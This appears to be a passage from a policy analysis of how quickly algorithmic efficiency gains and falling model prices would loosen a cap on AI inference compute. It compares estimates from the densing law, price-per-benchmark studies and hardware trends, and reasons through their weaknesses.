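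Roberts and colleagues asked which model does best with a fixed inference budget, which is close to the choice a developer would face under a cap. They gave smaller models more attempts at each problem. A budget of 140 billion FLOP per token allows one pass through a 70-billion-parameter model or ten passes through a 7-billion-parameter one. If the smaller model has a 15% chance of solving a problem on each attempt and the attempts are independent, it has about an 80% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts.

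They fitted their formulas to 106 models and found that the best choice was much smaller, and trained for much longer, than the 20-token rule recommends. New models they trained this way outperformed conventional ones, but all the models had fewer than a billion parameters and the tasks were simple. The score also counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. That suits programming, where tests can identify the working attempt, but it overstates how well small models do on questions where the correct answer is hard to identify.

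### The exchange between training and inference

Villalobos and Atkinson estimated in 2023 that cutting either training or inference compute tenfold requires increasing the other somewhat more than tenfold. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces this rule of thumb. They also estimated that overtraining can cut inference compute at most fivefold, which requires about 16 times more training compute. The formula above gives about 11 times more training compute for the same saving.

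Without a cap, a developer has a reason to stop shifting compute from inference to training well before the maximum. Epoch AI gives the example of a lab that uses 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference. If the lab uses ten times as much on training and a tenth as much on inference, users get the same quality and the total falls from 101 units to 20. Any further shift would raise the total. A binding cap removes this reason to stop, because the developer can't lawfully buy more inference at any price. It can keep adding training compute for as long as doing so reduces the compute needed for inference. According to Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns*, this exchange works only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude.

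Ruiloba Portilla estimated the tradeoff between training and inference from newer models, including ones that reason at length. He compared how many tokens models needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. He estimated that cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires about 25 times as much inference (1.4 orders of magnitude). However, the token counts he gives, 111,300 for the models with more training and 1.6 million for those with less, differ by a factor of only 14.

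Tokens are also an imperfect measure of compute, because a model with a tenth of the training compute is usually smaller. Under the 20-token rule, it would have about a third of the parameters, so 14 times as many tokens would take only about 4.5 times as many operations, and 25 times as many would take about 8. The result is therefore roughly compatible with Villalobos and Atkinson's rule, but too uncertain for a regulator to base a limit on.

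Ruiloba Portilla also found that developers have been moving steadily towards smaller models. He divided each model's parameter count by the optimal count for its training compute, using active parameters for mixtures of experts. This ratio fell to about 0.58 of its previous value each year, halving about every 15 months. At constant training compute, a model with 0.58 times the parameters is trained on 1.7 times as many tokens, so the number of tokens per parameter roughly triples each year.

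Models can still grow in absolute terms. The optimal size rises with the square root of training compute, so if compute quadruples in a year, the optimal size doubles, and multiplying by the trend's factor of 0.58 gives a model 1.16 times as large as the year before. That factor measures how developers split their training compute between size and data, and two models on the trend line needn't be equally capable, so its inverse, about 1.7, isn't the rate at which the cap loosens.

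### The densing law

A more direct measure would compare models of equal capability. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, proposed one called capability density:

**density = parameters a reference model would need for the same score ÷ actual parameters**

A 4-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. To build the reference scale, Xiao and colleagues trained six series of small models, the largest with about 0.8 billion parameters. They fitted one curve that predicts loss on the test answers from model size and training data, and another that predicts test scores from that loss. For the second curve, they also used stronger existing models. They then calculated densities for 29 open models released since early 2023, using five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming.

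The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, or a factor of 12 a year. *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, from Tsinghua University, reports a doubling time of 3.5 months, or a factor of 11 a year, from a later analysis of 51 models released up to April 2025. If a fixed cap loosened at that rate, it would allow more than a hundred times as much work after two years.

Comparisons between pairs of models are less uniform. Xiao and colleagues' main example is MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released in February 2024, which matched or beat Mistral-7B, released four months earlier, with 35% of the parameters. That is slightly faster than the fitted trend. For a longer period, Li (2026) gives the example in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* of a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter one from 2023 on the knowledge test MMLU, though he doesn't name the models. A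 tenfold reduction over about three years is one halving every 11 months. At the densing law's rate of one halving every 3.5 months, the matching model would need only about 60 million parameters. Li's example doesn't rule out that a smaller model could also match, but the reduction it shows is far less than the densing law predicts.

The densing law may overstate the trend for several reasons. Xiao and colleagues extrapolate from tiny reference models to models tens or hundreds of times larger. Some of the authors work at ModelBest, and their group developed the MiniCPM models, which supplied the training text for the reference scale and also rank among the densest models in the sample. The authors acknowledge that some developers train on material similar to the test questions, and that some models are over-optimised for popular tests. A small model tuned this way looks denser without being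 more useful. The law also follows only the best model at each date, so a single inflated score can move the trend.

Sturgeon and Chan (2026), in *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, also object that developers may simply be spending more and more training compute on small models. The definition of density makes this likely, because it compares every model with a reference trained on 1 trillion tokens. A developer who used exactly the reference method but trained on 15 trillion tokens would get a density above 1. Xiao and colleagues themselves attribute much of the rise in density to more and better data, noting that Llama 1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion.

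Under a cap on inference, a smaller model saves the operator the same number of operations whether it comes from a better method or a longer training run. But the difference matters for how long the trend can last, because longer training brings smaller and smaller savings, as the overtraining table shows.

Xiao and colleagues also found that shrinking an existing model isn't enough to raise its density. They examined several models that developers had distilled from larger ones, in some cases after removing part of the larger model's weights. Only one, Gemma-2-9B, was denser than its original. They suggest that the others had too little training after compression. Most of these small models took less compute to run than their originals, but they lost more capability than their size alone would explain.

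Density doesn't account for answer length. Xiao and colleagues tested models that had not yet been trained in extended reasoning, and they suggest that future versions of the measure should count inference operations instead of parameters. A reasoning model half the size of its predecessor saves no compute under a cap if it needs twice as many tokens per task.

### What small models lose

The clearest loss in small models is knowledge of rare facts. Li wrote 1,400 factual questions in seven levels of obscurity, from the capital of Portugal to the research field of little-known computer scientists, and used them to test open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size raised the score by about 15 percentage points. If density for these questions had doubled every few months, scores at a fixed size would have risen by about 1.3 points a month. They actually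 rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Li's explanation is that a model can work out the answer to a maths problem but has to store an arbitrary fact. Even if it can narrow a university's founding date to 500 plausible years, it must still store about 9 bits to identify the right one. Published estimates put a model's storage capacity at 2 to 4 bits per parameter, and better training methods can't compress the facts themselves.

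Sturgeon and Chan checked this work and found serious faults. They flagged 131 of the questions as ambiguous or wrong, found that the scoring code didn't match the paper's description, and rejected Li's estimates of the size of closed models. But the lack of improvement over time held in every test they ran, including those that controlled for developer and model family. They conclude that the densing law fails for rare facts but don't claim it fails in general, since models of a given size have improved a lot on tests such as MMLU and the programming test HumanEval.

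A cap on operations may do little to limit how many facts a model can recall. Li found that a mixture-of-experts model's knowledge depends more on its total parameters than on its active ones. Sturgeon and Chan think his statistics exaggerate the difference, but they agree that a mixture with 600 billion total parameters recalls facts about as well as a dense model of that size. A developer can therefore add parameters to store more facts while keeping the number active for each token, and so the operations per token, low.

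A small model can also look facts up, though this uses some of the compute it saves. An 8-billion-parameter model that reads 5,000 tokens of search results performs about 8×10^13 operations, the same as a 400-billion-parameter model writing a 100-token answer from memory.

Small models are also less reliable when they don't know an answer. Sturgeon and Chan found that they refuse less often than large models and invent more answers. With one point for a correct answer, none for a refusal and minus one for an error, models below 1 billion parameters averaged about −0.39 and those above 500 billion about 0.51. Heavy overtraining may add another weakness, since Roberts and colleagues report that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune.

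On harder tasks, small models may gain less from longer reasoning. Ruiloba Portilla compared gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at low and high reasoning effort. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests AI agents, the smaller model gained more. He suggests the larger model's advantage grows with the difficulty of the task, and perhaps with its length. The evidence is weak because each trend line is based on two settings of one model.

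Some skills may require a minimum model size. Ruiloba Portilla cites work by Huang and colleagues, who found a critical size below which models can't learn rare and complex tasks even with unlimited data. Common tasks dominate the training text and use up the model's capacity, leaving too little for the rare ones. An average score can hide this, because a small model may match a large one on nearly all of a test and still lack the few abilities that a user or regulator cares about most.

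### Training caps that count the teacher

Aguirre's limit on total compute covers the teacher as well as the student, because a different teacher would have produced a different student. The limit restricts how much compute a developer can put into the two models together, but it has almost no effect on how efficiently the student runs.

Take a teacher with 400 billion active parameters that trains on 8 trillion tokens, and a dense student with 8 billion parameters that learns from the teacher's probabilities on another 8 trillion. Busbridge and colleagues' accounting method, simplified to 2 FLOP per parameter per token, gives three costs:

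- training the teacher takes about 1.9×10^25 FLOP
- producing its probabilities for the student's text takes 6.4×10^24
- training the student takes 3.8×10^23

The total is about 2.6×10^25 FLOP, of which the teacher accounts for more than 98%. That is under 3% of Aguirre's limit of 10^27.

The student needs 1.6×10^10 FLOP per token to run, compared with 8×10^11 for the teacher. Under the rate cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, an operator could generate about 6 billion tokens per second with the student, 50 times the 125 million possible with the teacher. The student's figure includes no compute for the teacher, which finished its work before the student went into service.

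A stricter training limit could make distillation less attractive, or slow it by holding back better teacher models. According to Busbridge and colleagues' result, a developer right at the limit would do better to spend its whole allowance on ordinary training of the small model. But that model would still have 8 billion parameters and need as few operations per token as a distilled one. A regulator could add a share of the training compute to the student's legal rate, but would have to get the figure from the developer's records, since a meter on the student's chips would measure only the student's own operations.

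## How fast the cost of a fixed capability has fallen

Ideally, a regulator would measure how quickly a cap loosens by comparing how many operations the most efficient system needed for the same task in successive years. Companies rarely publish such figures, but they do publish prices, so several researchers have measured how fast the price of a fixed level of performance falls. Their estimates range from less than 2-fold to 900-fold a year.

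### Fitting a curve to the cheapest models

Most of these studies start from a score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. The researcher lists the models that reach the score in order of release and keeps each one that is cheaper than every earlier model on the list. An exponential curve through the remaining prices then gives the yearly rate:

**price after t years = starting price ÷ f^t**

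If a price falls by a factor of f each year, it halves every 12 × log 2 ÷ log f months. For example, a price that falls tenfold each year halves about every 3.6 months.

In March 2025, the research group Epoch AI applied this method to GPT-4's score of 33% on the science test GPQA Diamond. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. GPT-4 Turbo reached the score for $15 that November, Claude 3 Haiku for $0.50 the next March, and Microsoft's small model Phi 4 for $0.12 in December 2024. The fitted curve falls by a factor of 40 a year, while the first and last prices alone give a factor of about 27 a year. The curve is steeper because it starts at $53, above GPT-4's actual price, and ends at $0.08, below Phi 4's.

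### Price per token

Epoch AI measured how fast the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell, for 21 combinations of benchmark and score, using prices from November 2021 to February 2025. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, and included a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Each price is an average of input and output token prices, with input weighted three times as heavily as output. Prices fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year, with a median of 50.

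In the slowest trend in that range, the price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on the programming test HumanEval fell 27-fold in 18 months. In the fastest, the price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond fell from $7.50 to $0.12 in seven months. That trend is based on just four prices, and the factor of 900 comes from extrapolating it to a full year.

The last of those four prices is Phi 4's. Without Phi 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash become the cheapest models to reach the score, and the same calculation gives a factor of about 150 instead of 900. Phi 4 is also the final point in 9 of the 21 trends, so if its benchmark scores overstate its ability, all nine are too steep.

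Other studies of token prices found both faster and slower declines. Ruiloba Portilla cites Scher's estimate that prices fell by a factor of 82 a year. Appenzeller, at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, estimated a factor of about 10 in 2024.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found much slower declines using 62 prices from 2020 to 2026. Prices halved every 1.10 years among the cheapest models, every 1.55 years in the middle of the market and every 3.59 years among flagship models. But Du sorts models into these tiers by price, with the cheapest tier below $0.50 per million input tokens and the flagship tier above $5. When a capability becomes cheap enough to move to a lower tier, the trend in its old tier doesn't record the fall. The fitted curves also explain only 19%, 31% and 3% of the variation in log prices in the three tiers, respectively. Du's figures describe what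 companies charge for each class of product, so a regulator can't use them to determine how fast the price of a fixed capability falls.

Zhu (*The Price of Intelligence*, 2026) measured price changes across the whole market with a method that statistical agencies use for computers. Zhu combined 4,605 benchmark scores into one capability number per model, then estimated how the posted price of a model of a given capability changed from month to month. Between January 2025 and July 2026, that price fell by about 40% a year, or a factor of 1.7 a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%.

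This decline came entirely from new models that offered more capability at similar prices. The prices of models already on sale fell by only 7% a year. Half the total decline came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. Between January and July 2026 the index didn't fall.

The cheapest models matter more for a cap than the market as a whole, because an operator at the legal limit can choose the most efficient model available. Zhu also tracked the lowest price among models above a fixed capability level. For a level that only the top quarter of models exceeded in January 2025, that price fell by a factor of about 2.3 a year. The estimate is very uncertain, but it is still far below Epoch AI's median of 50.

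### Cost per task

Token prices can mislead when some models generate many more tokens than others. If a new model costs half as much per token but needs ten times as many tokens, the task costs five times as much. Other studies therefore measured the cost of running a whole benchmark or answering one question.

Gundlach and colleagues multiplied token prices by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. They recovered old prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from archived web pages of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tracks the prices and scores of AI models. They then fitted one equation to models with many different scores:

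**log of benchmark cost = a + b × score + c × time**

The coefficient c gives the yearly change in cost at a constant score. The score is on a logit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. The main analysis excludes any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price.

On GPQA Diamond, the cost fell by a factor of 5.3 a year, with a 90% interval from 2.4 to 11.5. On practice papers for AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the factor was 11.7, with an interval from 5.3 to 25.9. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software faults, the estimated factor was 4.7, but it came from only 13 data points and the interval ran from 0.7 to 32, so the cost could have risen.

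Erol and colleagues (2025) used a different unit, the expected cost of one correct answer. If an attempt costs $0.02 and succeeds 40% of the time, a correct answer costs $0.05. According to Gundlach and colleagues, this cost fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on the mathematics test MATH-500 and 3.23 a year on the 2024 AIME papers. The measure doesn't hold a model's score constant, so a cheap, unreliable model can beat an expensive, reliable one. The measure suits tasks where the user can check each answer and try again, but less so those where mistakes are hard to spot.

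Epoch AI has since produced an estimate that covers a longer period. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) reports that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or a factor of 13 a year. The estimate covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. It tracks the cheapest way to reach each score across models, reasoning settings and token limits.

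*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an example from GPQA Diamond. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% at an average cost of $0.30 per question. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna could do the same for about $0.0004. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes this as a roughly 725-fold fall in under 18 months. That is a factor of about 80 a year, six times the average rate.

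Ruiloba Portilla calculated the cost of running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score, and fitted a separate cost trend to each of several score levels. In the median trend, the cost fell by a factor of 73 a year. When he averaged the trends, giving more weight to those with smaller standard errors, the factor was about 32,000 a year.

The 32,000 figure comes mostly from one score level, 20 points on the index. The trend there starts with OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, which had a high price per token and used many tokens. Without that level, the weighted average drops to a factor of 27. Weighting by standard error normally makes an average more reliable, but if a few prices lie close to a steep line, which can happen by chance, that line gets most of the weight.

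The cost of hard programming tasks has fallen at a rate similar to Ruiloba Portilla's median. On WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks, the cost of reaching a given score halved about every two months from mid-2023 to mid-2025, which is a fall of roughly 65 times a year. Reaching GPT-4's score cost about $0.60 per task at first, and Llama 3.3 70B later matched it for $0.0014. Other standard ways of fitting a trend line to the same data give halving times of 1.7 to 2.4 months.

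CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* (2026) gives a less formal estimate, also using Artificial Analysis's costs per task. By this estimate, a given capability cost about a thirtieth as much in August 2026 as a year earlier, and the decline was speeding up.

### Why the estimates differ

The measured fall in price depends heavily on which model sets the starting price. In Epoch AI's 2025 analysis, each trend starts with a model that had just set a record, and such models are often large and expensive. If a company releases a flagship model at $10 per task and, a month later, a smaller one that scores the same for $1, the trend begins with a tenfold fall in a month. If the company had released both on the same day, the trend would have started at $1 and shown no such fall, although the technology would be the same. Starting prices like these explain why o1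 had such a large effect on Ruiloba Portilla's average.

Including models that were never the best value also lowers the estimates. When Gundlach and colleagues used every model in their data, the yearly factors fell from 5.3 to 3.8 on GPQA Diamond, from 11.7 to 7.0 on AIME and from 4.7 to 1.6 on SWE-bench Verified. In an earlier analysis of open models, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues got an average factor of about 12 by tracking the cheapest models in each score band, and 3 to 4 by fitting one equation to all models.

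The lower figures aren't necessarily more accurate. A developer may design a model for speed, or for an ability the benchmark doesn't test, and its price is then poor evidence of the cheapest way to reach a given score. Estimates also depend on how much weight heavily used models get. For 56 models with usage records from 2025, Zhu found that prices at constant capability fell about sevenfold in a year, and more than twentyfold when heavily used models counted for more.

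The choice of unit, price per token or the full cost of running a benchmark, explains part of the gap between Epoch AI's early figures and later ones. Epoch AI left reasoning models out of its token prices because they produce so many more tokens than other models. It checked six trends against the full cost of running the benchmarks, and the two measures mostly agreed. In the worst case, the full cost fell by a factor of 200 a year and the price per token by a factor of 400. So for models that don't reason at length, the unit can't account for most of the difference between Epoch AI's median of 50 and Gundlach and colleagues' 5 to 12.

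The effect of the period studied is harder to determine. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that their rates are lower partly because their data begin in April 2024, after what may have been an unusually fast early phase. But when Epoch AI removed its data from before January 2024, the median rose from 50 to 200. Both results could hold if prices fell fastest in 2024 and more slowly afterwards. Du found a break in the trend in May 2024, when the release of GPT-4o and a price war started by DeepSeek brought prices down quickly. It isn't yet clear whether the decline has since slowed. Zhu's flat index for early 2026 suggests that it has, but CatalystNeuro's figures suggest the opposite, and with GPT-5.6 Luna at least one capability kept getting cheaper very quickly into mid-2026.

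Estimates also vary with the task and the score the researcher chooses. If a model first reached that score recently, the trend may cover only a few months, and a small difference in release dates can greatly change the estimated yearly rate.

Benchmark contamination, when test questions end up in training data, can exaggerate price falls just as it can exaggerate the densing law. It can make a cheap new model seem to match an expensive old one when it doesn't. Zhu flagged six benchmarks whose results differed between older and newer models in a way that could reflect contamination. Removing them hardly changed the ranking of models, but it changed the estimated gaps between them. The estimated annual price fall shrank from 53% to 30% under one of Zhu's three ways of handling measurement error, and from 59% to 32% under another. Under the third, the change was smaller and could have been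 due to chance.

Zhu's result shows that researchers can agree on which models are better and still disagree about how fast a fixed capability gets cheaper. It doesn't show that other estimates are wrong by the same proportion.

### Halving times

The table converts the main estimates to the same two units. Each estimate follows the cheapest or best-value models, except in the rows for Du and Zhu.

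| Estimate | What the price buys | Factor per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI in 2025, fastest trend | Tokens | 900 | 1.2 months |
| Epoch AI in 2025, median | Tokens | 50 | 2.1 months |
| Epoch AI in 2025, slowest trend | Tokens | 9 | 3.8 months |
| Ruiloba Portilla, median | A run of the Intelligence Index | 73 | 1.9 months |
| Ruiloba Portilla, weighted average without the level affected by o1 | A run of the Intelligence Index | 27 | 2.5 months |
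| WeirdML | A programming task | About 65 | 2.0 months |
| Erol and colleagues, MATH-500 | A correct answer | 24.5 | 2.6 months |
| Erol and colleagues, AIME 2024 | A correct answer | 3.2 | 7.1 months |
| Roodman | A fixed score on five benchmarks | 13 | 3.2 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, AIME | A run of the benchmark | 11.7 | 3.4 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, GPQA Diamond | A run of the benchmark | 5.3 | 5.0 months |
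| Gundlach and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | A run of the benchmark | 4.7 | 5.4 months |
| Du, cheapest tier | Tokens, capability not held constant | 1.9 | 13 months |
| Zhu, main estimate | Tokens, across the whole market | 1.7 | 16 months |

The most useful estimates for a regulator are probably those of Roodman and of Gundlach and colleagues, which put the fall in cost at a factor of roughly 5 to 13 a year. They measure the cost of whole tasks, follow the models that give the best value, and depend less on a single early price than the highest estimates do. Even this narrower range compounds to a large difference after three years, when a task would be 125 times cheaper at the low end and about 2,200 times cheaper at the high end.

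Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task and could not establish that it had fallen at constant capability. This is weak evidence against Roodman's estimate, because Zhu had only one measurement of token use, from mid-2026, and applied it to every earlier month. Zhu's data also included only 14 of the 87 models that, in the data behind Roodman's report, were the cheapest way to reach some score.

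All of these figures are prices, but a compute rate cap limits operations. A company can cut its price without reducing the operations per task, by accepting a smaller profit or by buying chips that do the same arithmetic for less money. It can also store the model in fewer bits, which raised Beam's output per chip but left its operations per token essentially unchanged. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) attributes the gap between raw price falls and efficiency gains partly to hardware and pricing. A regulator who wanted to keep a cap on performed operations equally strict, and lowered it as fast as prices fall, would therefore probably make it stricter each year.

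## Which part of the price fall loosens a compute cap

A price fall loosens a compute cap only to the extent that it comes from using less computing per task. The price of a task can be written as:

**price per task = (operations per task ÷ utilisation) × hardware cost per rated operation × markup**

The part in brackets is the rated computing capacity the task takes up, with each chip rated at its 16-bit speed. A cap on rated throughput loosens when this quantity falls, but a cap on operations performed loosens only when each task takes fewer operations.

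Suppose an operator cuts the price of a task from $1.00 to $0.10 in a year. Operations per task fell by a factor of 4, utilisation rose by a third, hardware became 1.5 times cheaper and the markup shrank from 50% to 20%. Together these changes account for the tenfold price fall. At the cap, the operator can now do 4 times as many tasks if the cap applies to operations performed, or 5.3 times as many if it applies to rated throughput. If a regulator lowered the cap tenfold to match the price fall, the operator's maximum output would drop to 40% or 53% of its original level, respectively.

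Cheaper chips let more companies reach the cap. According to Epoch AI, an H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025, so the roughly 100,000 needed to reach Aguirre's cap would have cost about $2.6 billion, not counting servers and buildings. Performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year since 2023. After five more years at that rate, the same rated throughput would cost about $350 million. The limit on each system would stay the same, but inspectors would probably have many more systems to watch.

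### From prices to operations

Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove markups and hardware costs from the price data. They began with their regression estimate that prices for the best-value models on GPQA Diamond fell 5.3-fold per year.

They then reran the regression on open-weight models alone. Anyone can download and host such a model, so competition should keep hosts from charging much more than their costs. Using the lowest price offered for each model, they got a yearly factor of 4.6.

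Finally, Gundlach and colleagues divided by a hardware trend. If the cost of a given amount of hardware performance falls by 30% a year, it falls by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43. Dividing 4.6 by 1.43 leaves 3.2, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8. They call this remainder algorithmic progress.

| Yearly factor | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Best-value models, open and closed | 5.3 | 11.7 |
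| Best-value open models | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Ratio of the two, a rough measure of competition | 1.15 | 2.5 |
| Hardware | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Remainder for best-value open models | 3.2 (1.5 to 6.8) | 3.3 (1.4 to 7.9) |
| Remainder for all open models | 0.85 (0.43 to 1.7) | 1.9 (0.96 to 3.6) |

The estimated price falls on the two benchmarks differ by a factor of two when closed models are included, but hardly at all for open models alone. This is some evidence that shrinking markups on closed models caused much of the faster fall on AIME. There is no open-model estimate for software engineering, because nearly all the models with SWE-bench Verified results were closed.

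*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses the 3.2 figure as its primary estimate of inference efficiency, with the caveat that it comes from a small set of open models over a short period. Pooling it with three estimates of training efficiency gives a factor of 2.5 a year, with a range of about 1.5 to 7.5. The pooled figure is harder to apply to a cap on inference because three of its four inputs measure the compute needed to train a model.

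### Best-value models and average ones

The remainder for all open models on GPQA Diamond is below 1, which, taken literally, means the compute needed for a given score rose by about 18% a year. But the interval also allows for no change or a moderate fall.

Part of the gap between 0.85 and 3.2 arises because Gundlach and colleagues kept only the best-value models, leaving out any that an earlier model had beaten. A poor-value model from the start of the period stays in the sample because there was no earlier model to beat it, while an equally poor one from the end is left out. This makes the decline look steeper than it was.

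Still, the best models can improve even when the average does not. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested 86 models released between July 2024 and August 2026. In their main comparison, only 21 of 82 configurations offered the best trade-off between score and energy. The typical configuration among the rest used 2.6 to 4.8 times as much energy as an alternative that scored at least as well. For example, a Granite model with reasoning switched on scored 77.6 and used 1,307 watt-hours, while a Gemma model without reasoning scored 79.5 and used 49 watt-hours.

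An operator at its legal limit has a strong reason to choose the Gemma model, so the best-value estimate is the right starting point. The true rate is probably somewhat below 3.2.

### Whether open models sell at cost

A constant markup doesn't affect the estimate, because it raises the first price and the last by the same proportion, but a shrinking markup makes the estimate too high. If profit fell from half of the price to a fifth over the 19 months of the data, the price would fall by a factor of 1.6, or about 1.35 a year, with no change in computing. The remainder would then be a factor of 2.4 a year instead of 3.2.

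In an earlier analysis, Gundlach and colleagues explained that they used the lowest price because the developers of open models often charge much more than independent hosts. They also acknowledge that many hosts set prices for fast service, which needs more hardware per token than slow service in large batches. If hosts moved towards larger batches during the period, the price would have fallen because utilisation rose, even if each token took as many operations as before.

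The regression also treats each change in a model's price as a new data point, even though the model performs the same operations after a host cuts its price. Counting these cuts probably has only a small effect, since Zhu found that prices of models already on sale fell by just 7% a year.

### Whether one hardware trend fits

The hardware trend comes from Epoch AI, which took the launch prices of leading data-centre chips, added each chip's share of the cost of an eight-chip server and adjusted for inflation. Gundlach and colleagues read the result as a 30% yearly fall in cost, but according to the title of the source they cite, performance per dollar improves by around 30%, a factor of 1.3. Dividing the price fall by 1.3 leaves a factor of 3.5.

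Hardware performance per dollar also did not grow steadily over these years. In Epoch AI's newer data on chip sales, it grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The model prices run from April 2024 to November 2025, so they mostly come from the fast phase. Chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024, and dividing the price fall by 1.91 leaves a factor of only 2.4. That probably overcorrects, because hosts keep older chips running for years. The published interval leaves out uncertainty in the hardware trend, so it is too narrow.

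Purchase prices leave out electricity and cooling, as Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes about a similar series. This omission matters less. When Yang and Armour compared four systems at equal output, the chips cost $24,000 to $34,000 second-hand and their electricity cost $500 to $1,700 a year.

The earlier analysis by Gundlach and colleagues doesn't rely on the hardware trend, because it compares what hosts charged in mid-2025 for old and new models, all running on current chips. The comparison gives a price fall of roughly 3 to 12 times a year, which suggests that the hardware correction isn't what produces the result. But it uses prices per token, so it doesn't account for any increase in the length of answers.

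### What the remainder contains

"Algorithmic progress" here means the part of the price fall that remains after removing the effects of markups and hardware. It includes distillation, mixtures of experts and better training data, which reduce the number of operations a task needs. Gundlach and colleagues state that it also includes quantization and better scheduling, which don't reduce that number.

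Better data may account for a large part of the price fall. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter argues that much of the measured progress in training comes from better data, including text that stronger models generate.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) proposes that distillation explains most of the threefold yearly fall. As the largest models improve, the small models trained on their outputs improve too, and reach scores that once needed a much bigger model. The essay has no measurements to support this, but if it is right, most of the remainder is a real saving in operations.

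The essay also warns against counting the same gain twice. When a new chip handles 8-bit numbers faster and engineers adapt a model to use them, an analyst could credit the saving to hardware or to algorithms. Epoch AI's chip-sales series multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each, so a chip that runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16 gets the same score at either precision. Dividing the price fall by that series therefore leaves the gain from lower precision in the remainder.

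Rough figures exist for how much of the remainder comes from lower precision and serving software. Yang and Armour compared 28 pairs of 16-bit and 8-bit versions of the same model. The 8-bit versions used 27% less energy, and their scores fell by a median of 0.15 points. Beam's output per chip rose by a factor of 1.5 after the same change. If hosts made that switch once during the 19 months, the 1.5-fold gain would account for a factor of about 1.3 a year.

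Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) suggests a larger effect. It reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while rated 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of rated capacity could do about 1.8 times as much work. That gain may have come from better memory and faster links between chips as well as from software. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, by contrast, predicts that utilisation will stay roughly level from year to year, because each new generation of chips is harder to use fully.

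Dividing 3.2 by 1.3 leaves a factor of 2.5 for operations per task, and dividing it by 1.8 leaves a factor of 1.8. The second calculation is less certain because it combines figures from different years.

### Energy per prompt

Markups and chip prices don't affect energy measurements. But energy use also depends on how efficient the chips are, how many bits the model uses and how many requests it serves at once.

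Google has reported the largest improvement. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that the median text prompt in the Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, one thirty-third of the amount a year earlier. It attributes a factor of 23 to better models and a factor of 1.4 to better use of the machines.

Neither number is a loosening rate, because the median prompt isn't a fixed task. Elsworth and colleagues find the median by ranking the models behind the app by average energy per prompt and reporting the average for the model that serves the middle prompt. The result therefore depends heavily on which model handles most of the traffic. For example, an app might have a large model that uses 3 watt-hours per prompt and a small one that uses 0.1. If the small model's share of prompts grows from 45% to 55%, the median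 falls thirtyfold, while total energy for the same number of prompts falls by only 17%.

Google also says in *Our approach to energy innovation and AI's environmental footprint* that its responses improved over the same period. This makes a real efficiency gain likely, but the comparison doesn't hold quality or prompt difficulty constant. Elsworth and colleagues also attribute the gain partly to lower precision, speculative decoding and Google's own chips, none of which reduces operations per task.

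### Intelligence per watt

*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) studied models small enough to run on a personal computer or workstation. It divided the share of queries each model handled successfully by the power the model drew. The highest ratio rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025, and the paper attributes a factor of 3.1 to models and 1.7 to hardware.

Gundlach and colleagues cite the factor of 3.1 as close to their own estimate, but the two aren't comparable. The 3.1 covers two years, so the yearly factor is about 1.8. It also measures the increase in the success rate, from 23.2% to 71.3%. A cap loosens as the computing needed for a constant success rate falls, and that yearly fall could be a much larger or smaller factor.

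Success per watt also doesn't account for time, so two models that draw the same power and succeed equally often get the same score even if one takes ten times as long. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore also measured success per joule. It rose 18-fold, but they still attributed a factor of about 3 to models.

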